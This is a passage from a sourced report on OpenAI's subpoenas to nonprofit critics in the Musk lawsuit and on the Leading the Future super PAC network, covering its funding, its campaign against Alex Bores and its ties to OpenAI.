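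The fifth, sixth and seventh requests have no such limits. OpenAI could learn from the fourth request whether Musk had given Encode money, without needing a list of everyone else who had. The sixth covers nearly everything Encode had written or received about the restructuring, including Encode's plans to oppose it.

The seventh request covers all documents about SB 53, "including" any that concern Musk's involvement. If a legislative aide had texted Calvin to ask whether the bill's whistleblower protections applied to contractors, the request would have covered that text, even though it had nothing to do with Musk. It would also have covered any messages from OpenAI employees who had spoken to Encode in confidence about the bill.

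Kwon said in a second post that "all" documents is standard opening language, which lawyers then narrow through objections and negotiation. He wrote that critics were focusing on one word and ignoring the hundreds that showed what OpenAI was seeking. But the same lawyers wrote the eighth request more narrowly, asking for documents about Musk's involvement in the open letter rather than every document about the letter. If they had written the seventh the same way, it would have covered only his involvement in Encode's work on SB 53.

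### The other recipients

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Six had not been involved in the Musk lawsuit and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief, according to Particle.news' summary of the coverage, *OpenAI's Subpoenas Draw Backlash From Nonprofits in Musk Lawsuit*.

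One of the six was the Midas Project. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, was traveling on August 19 when his roommate in Oklahoma texted that a man was at the door with legal papers. Two 15-page subpoenas then arrived by email, one for Johnston and one for the organization. The Midas Project had helped produce The OpenAI Files, a report on OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, and had organized an open letter about the restructuring, which received more than 10,000 signatures.

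Kwon also published Johnston's subpoena and emphasized that it did not mention SB 53. It otherwise resembled Calvin's. In it, OpenAI asked the Midas Project for all its funding sources and all documents on OpenAI's governance, possible changes to its structure and investments from for-profit companies. Johnston said that complying would have meant handing over practically a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had talked to about the restructuring. Some of the former employees had spoken to him confidentially. He said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, and its lawyers could have seen from his tax filing that the group took in less than $75,000 the previous year.

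Johnston's subpoena did not mention SB 53, which supports Kwon's statement that the bill was not the main target but does not explain why Calvin's subpoena included it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, another recipient, reportedly had to answer a request for all its documents on two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501. AB 501 might have barred OpenAI's restructuring, so it had some bearing on Musk's case. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 almost a year earlier.

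OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, a philanthropic organization that had asked California's attorney general to protect the OpenAI nonprofit's assets. Kwon wrote that groups without relevant information "can simply respond that way." But Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that it had informed OpenAI at a meeting months before the subpoena that it had no financial or other relationship with Musk.

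### The legal arguments

Kwon argued that a group that enters a lawsuit should expect questions about its involvement. He wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that a safety organization siding with Musk raised "legitimate questions about what is going on." OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics were working with a commercial competitor. Kwon added that several groups had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that the same questions about money and coordination applied to them.

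Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee and litigator, answered that Encode was not a party to the case. It had given the court its view only on whether stopping the restructuring would serve the public interest. He said nonprofits often do this, and that it is highly unusual for a company to subpoena them for it. Delaware's attorney general had also filed an amicus brief, and Page joked that her subpoena must be on its way. Page has an interest in the dispute because he had worked with several of the subpoena recipients on a letter opposing the restructuring.

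Page accepted that OpenAI's counterclaims entitled it to some information from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment. But he argued that its requests had to be well-founded and narrowly tailored, because the First Amendment protects freedom of association and nobody has a general right to know who funds their critics. All the groups he discussed had publicly criticized Musk, and he saw nothing connecting them to Musk except their shared opposition to the restructuring.

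Two precedents that thezvi cited support this argument. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California protected the internal communications of a ballot measure campaign from discovery. It required litigants seeking such material to show that it is highly relevant and that their request is carefully tailored. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, because the rule was not narrowly tailored to the state's interest in preventing fraud. These cases allow questions about Musk's money, but they make it hard to defend a request for every funder, or for all of Encode's communications about a bill.

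Page was less persuasive when he said OpenAI could have learned who funded Encode's effort by reading its brief. The funding statement in the brief covers only money given to prepare and submit it, not Encode's general budget. Kwon was right that this left some of the group's funding undisclosed, but his suspicion about Encode's motives had little basis. Many people who worried about AI safety opposed the restructuring, and Hinton publicly supported the brief.

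James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's possible funding of nonprofits was relevant to the lawsuit. He thought sweeping requests might be appropriate in litigation between giant companies but were "really oppressive" for small nonprofits. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

### What the judge criticized

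Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. The criticism concerned discovery about Musk's takeover bid, though other critics repeated it as if it concerned the nonprofits. The court had allowed OpenAI to seek documents on the bid and on Musk's past plans for the company. In August, the court said it was reconsidering that permission after seeing the scope of the discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening."

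OpenAI's lawyers denied that their requests were sprawling, saying they were targeted and covered "weeks, not years," Malay Mail (2025) reported. Musk's side had said it lacked documents because the bidders communicated mostly by word of mouth, and OpenAI argued that this made it more important to question Musk and his co-bidders under oath. On August 29, the magistrate judge ruled that further discovery into the bid and any involvement by Meta or Zuckerberg had to wait, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025).

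The ninth request to Calvin concerned the bid, and two others mentioned Meta. The order therefore overlapped with his subpoena, but it was not a ruling on it. The magistrate judge did not criticize the requests about SB 53 or Encode's funders.

### What the recipients lost

A lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking a judge, but a recipient who objects in writing does not have to produce the documents unless a court orders it. Encode objected and produced nothing. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon called the exchanges between the two sides' lawyers civil, and said Encode's counsel had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," he wrote. Kwon had said that broad opening requests are normally followed by an offer to narrow them, but neither he nor Calvin described OpenAI making one.

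Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston also avoided handing over everything OpenAI had asked for. He told Field that the episode "kind of made us uninsurable." When he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

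A federal jury threw out Musk's lawsuit in the spring of 2026, as PBS reported.

### Who was responsible

Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had covered similar cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He suggested that OpenAI might have hired lawyers who are always this aggressive and failed to supervise them closely, which would explain the subpoenas without a plan to silence anyone. He thought the company would still be responsible for its lawyers' conduct.

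This explanation is plausible for the requests' broad wording, but less so for their questions about specific bills. Whoever wrote the requests matched them to each group's work, asking Encode about SB 53 and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about SB 1047. A litigation team could have done that by reading the groups' websites, so it does not prove that an executive instructed them. Kwon's response matters more for OpenAI's responsibility, because he could have said the lawyers had gone too far but instead called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation."

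Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote of the subpoenas in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but said OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one." He compared the episode to the earlier scandal over agreements that stopped departing employees from criticizing the company, a mistake he said OpenAI had admitted and corrected.

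Several critics blamed Lehane. Calvin cited his reputation and past clients, and thezvi called the suspicion of a vast conspiracy "classic behavior" for the man behind the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy." The subpoenas resemble Lehane's stated method of exposing his critics' backers. He was also leading OpenAI's work on SB 53 when the company's lawyers asked for Encode's communications about the bill, so the answers could have been useful to him.

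None of this shows that Lehane proposed, approved or knew of the subpoenas in advance. According to Kwon, outside lawyers arranged the delivery and OpenAI's counsel dealt with Encode's lawyers. Kwon was the executive who publicly defended the requests, and he did not mention Lehane.

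## Leading the Future and OpenAI's ties to it

Leading the Future (LTF) is a network of political groups that supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI and a single federal standard in place of state laws. It launched in August 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Two political consultants run Leading the Future (LTF). Josh Vlasto used to work for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo and is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Lehane helped set up. Zac Moffatt was digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (2025) that at the launch they said "a vast force" was trying to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation,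 and that LTF would counter it.

### Structure

The lead super PAC, also called Leading the Future, raises most of the network's money and passes much of it on. The super PAC Think Big supports Democrats, and American Mission supports Republicans. In mid-October 2026, a fourth super PAC, Building the Future, began running ads for candidates who favor data centers. The network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, oversaw a $10 million advertising campaign for federal preemption, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*.

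The network has one arm for each party, so it can send opposite messages to different voters. In Utah, Think Big said the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA," while an ad in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior," as Koltai found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026).

The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, has filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) about the two arms' spending. It alleges that they sent over 90% of it through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence, which concealed the final recipients, Birnbaum (2026) reported for Bloomberg.

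### Pledges, receipts and spending

LTF's announcements describe a much larger operation than its federal filings do.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Backing announced at the launch, August 2025 | $100 million |
| Total LTF said it and its affiliates had raised by April 2026 | More than $140 million |
| Outside donations to the federal super PACs | About $76 million |
| Spending for or against federal candidates | $37.6 million |
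| Cash left after the November 2026 midterms | Just over $20 million |

The $140 million figure comes from a statement by LTF in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in writer Molly White's campaign finance tracker, lists combined receipts of $80.8 million. That sum appears to count $5 million twice, because NOTUS reported that most of Think Big's $5.5 million was a transfer from the lead super PAC. Without the transfer, the total is about $76 million. The rest of the $140 million could be gifts to Build American AI or state committees, or pledges that donors had not yet paid. The federal filings don't show how much belongs in each category.

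Four people gave nearly all the disclosed money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each in two installments. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each on September 12, 2025, together about a third of the total. LTF had said the couple would give $50 million, half of it in the first quarter of 2026. That second half did not arrive, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

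The network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. It spent another $8.2 million opposing candidates, all or nearly all of it against one Democrat, Alex Bores. These figures leave out the $5 million that LTF gave Build American AI in 2025, the $3 million it gave a Florida committee in early 2026, and its running costs.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

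Leading the Future made Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. It had already named New York as one of its first four states, and it opposed state AI laws in general. Defeating the sponsor of a prominent state AI law could also warn legislators elsewhere, as Fairshake had warned critics of crypto.

LTF ran ads attacking Bores over his earlier work at Palantir, the data analytics company. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, is one of LTF's donors.

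Bores had more outside money behind him than against him. Groups that favored AI safeguards spent over $19 million supporting him, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Most of it came from Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. In the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, Bores took 35% of the vote and lost to Micah Lasher by just over 4,000 votes, according to the Revolving Door Project. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, had endorsed Lasher.

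Encode's Nathan Calvin denied that LTF had caused the defeat. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he said Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. He also found it telling that LTF did not celebrate. Asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails."

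Calvin is an ally of Bores on AI policy, and the $19 million spent on Bores's behalf could explain much of his rise. The margin was small enough that the $8.2 million in attacks may have decided the race, but so may Nadler's endorsement. In any case, the result did little for LTF's policy goals, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data center construction.

LTF was more cautious after the primary. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public "despises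 the data center buildout."

The exception was South Carolina, where two LTF super PACs spent about $5 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates in safe seats, so the rate is a poor measure of its power. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs won all the safe races, but that most of the super PACs' money in competitive races went to losers. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

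### The evidence of a tie to OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It said that the Brockmans had supported LTF in a personal capacity and that the company "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations." It added in bold that no outside political group represented its views.

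A month earlier, Leamer had described the relationship differently, telling Transformer in text messages that he was "funded by four separate entities" and that OpenAI was "just one of them." When Transformer later asked who did what, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say," but that they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who "run LTF which funds my crew."

LTF's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, said that no group in the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

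These statements can mostly be reconciled. Leamer said his group's money came through LTF, which disclosed the $25 million as personal gifts from the Brockmans. He may have used "OpenAI" to mean its president. The Brockmans' money could have reached his group through LTF's transfers even though they gave it nothing directly. His texts are therefore weak evidence of a corporate donation, but outsiders cannot rule one out because Build American AI keeps its donors secret.

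Leamer's remark about funders having "a say" is harder to dismiss, because he ran one of the network's main groups and had no obvious reason to exaggerate OpenAI's influence. But he also said the funders spoke to Moffatt and Vlasto, so he may not have known firsthand what the funders said or whether it changed anything.

Lehane's part in founding the network is better established. Transformer reported that he was one of several people who advised on creating LTF, its partisan super PACs and Build American AI. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed that the founders consulted him when setting up the super PAC and said he has no current involvement. The company's June 1 post said that Brockman had donated but did not mention that Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, had advised the founders.

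Transformer wrote that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto to help lead LTF, and that neither OpenAI nor LTF denied this when asked. The lack of a denial is weak evidence, and no named witness has confirmed the story. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, calls LTF "the brainchild of Chris Lehane" and notes that Vlasto had also worked with him on Fairshake. That history makes the story about Vlasto plausible, but other founders might also have wanted him because they were copying Fairshake's model.

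Lehane reportedly kept giving informal advice after the launch. The Revolving Door Project argues that OpenAI's statement seems to contradict The Wall Street Journal's reporting on his involvement. Giving informal advice would not mean directing LTF, but it would be difficult to do without some knowledge of the group's activities.

In interviews in spring 2026, Lehane said he had advised Brockman on political giving only "in a very general way" and wanted LTF to be an "independent outside thing." He also criticized LTF, saying OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics." Sacha Haworth, executive director of the Tech Oversight Project, rejected such distancing, calling LTF and OpenAI "two sides of the same coin." In 2025, both wanted Congress to override state AI laws. But Andreessen Horowitz wanted the same thing and gave twice as much as the Brockmans, so it is unclear from LTF's early positions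 whose wishes it was following.

### The change of position on state laws

The two companies' interests diverged in 2026, which makes LTF's later conduct more informative. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 in Illinois shortly after OpenAI did, though the legislature had already passed the bill. LTF also endorsed the RAISE Act, despite having spent millions against its sponsor. The American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both bills.

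LTF had therefore moved toward OpenAI's position and away from that of its largest donors. Transformer drew attention to this shift because it is what one would expect if OpenAI had influence over the group. The shift does not show that anyone at OpenAI asked for it. LTF's leaders could read OpenAI's public statements themselves, and they had their own reasons to soften their message when voters were turning against the industry.

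The endorsements were also minor concessions. New York had enacted the RAISE Act months before LTF endorsed it, and Build American AI's endorsement came too late to affect the vote in Illinois. LTF meanwhile kept spending on candidates who opposed strict AI rules.

### The anonymous accounts

In its June 1 post, OpenAI wrote that groups involved in AI policy should not use "tactics like astroturfing," which means disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots movement. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous X accounts that The Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed.

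*Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*, a Bleeding the Future campaign page against Leading the Future, alleges that the network ran an account named "Jonathan Doomer" to frame activists and call for political violence. If so, the account was a more serious deception than ordinary astroturfing, because it would have fabricated evidence against the network's opponents.

Build American AI admitted that a contractor ran fake accounts, but this does not show that the group ordered or approved them. Lorenz had found a closer link to LTF's leadership in an earlier campaign that paid influencers to spread anti-China messages. The agency that ran it said it reported directly to Vlasto. No evidence has emerged in either case that Lehane or anyone else at OpenAI was involved.

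### Dissent among OpenAI's staff

OpenAI wrote its June 1 post after weeks of complaints from employees. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future, one employee told Transformer.

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which drew on internal Slack messages, reports that Jason Kwon previewed the post for staff on the day it came out. Some employees were pleased. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed it and said he disliked much of what he had heard about LTF. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, said staff could now show the post to congressional aides.

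On June 11, Brockman wrote to employees on Slack that he felt terrible that LTF had become "so much of a distraction for people here." He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and "have no plans to donate more at this time." He never announced this publicly, and it became widely known only when The New York Times reported it on September 30.

The title of Lovely's article credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter AI rules, attributed this to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Brockman's message partly supports these accounts, since he named the effect on staff as a concern. But he did not say that his colleagues had changed his mind about AI policy, and his wording, "at this time," left him free to give again.

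LTF had expected the second $25 million by the end of March, but it had not arrived when employees confronted Lehane in May. Brockman may already have been having doubts. He said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of LTF's spending decisions, according to The Wall Street Journal. Staff pressure probably helped get the payment canceled, but it may not have caused the delay.

Some employees also gave money to the other side. By July, seven had donated more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organizers founded with support from technology workers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that. He gave the same amount to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores. He told Wired that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

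Because the money came largely from one donor, it is a poor measure of how many employees opposed Brockman's spending. Other records suggest that Cerón Uribe was not alone. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, another congressional candidate. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, Pho and Waldron (2026) noted that these employees had sided with their company's main competitor, Anthropic, whose staff and executives gave to the same causes.

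Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told Fearn that the donations were a warning from the people who know the technology best. She also gave OpenAI some credit, saying the donations suggested that employees felt able to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders."

### Money on the pro-regulation side

LTF's opponents also have wealthy backers with a commercial interest in AI policy. Public First, one of these opponents, is a network with the same structure as LTF. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and a third super PAC raises money for both. The network also includes Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Former members of Congress from both parties lead the network.

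In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving Public First Action $20 million, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" of AI policy, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million to the Public First super PAC. The super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of the year, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

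Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. In the second quarter, the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent heavily on Bores. The nonprofit had other donors, so the transfer may not have broken Anthropic's condition. But when Anthropic's money pays for the nonprofit's other work, more of the remaining funds can go to campaigns, and the public cannot check whose money went where.

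By about July, the Public First super PACs had spent $20.8 million on federal races and LTF's had spent $24.7 million, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. LTF's super PACs had a much larger reserve, with $51.2 million still available. The much smaller Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June and hoped to reach $15 million.

The two large networks disagree less about AI than their campaigns suggest. Both accept some safeguards, including protections for children, and they disagree mainly about when federal rules should replace state laws. Critics of Anthropic say the policies it promotes in the name of safety would also benefit its business.

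The Campaign Legal Center objects to both networks. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), it counted more than $180 million in political giving by AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the midterms, and argued that this much spending drowns out ordinary voters.
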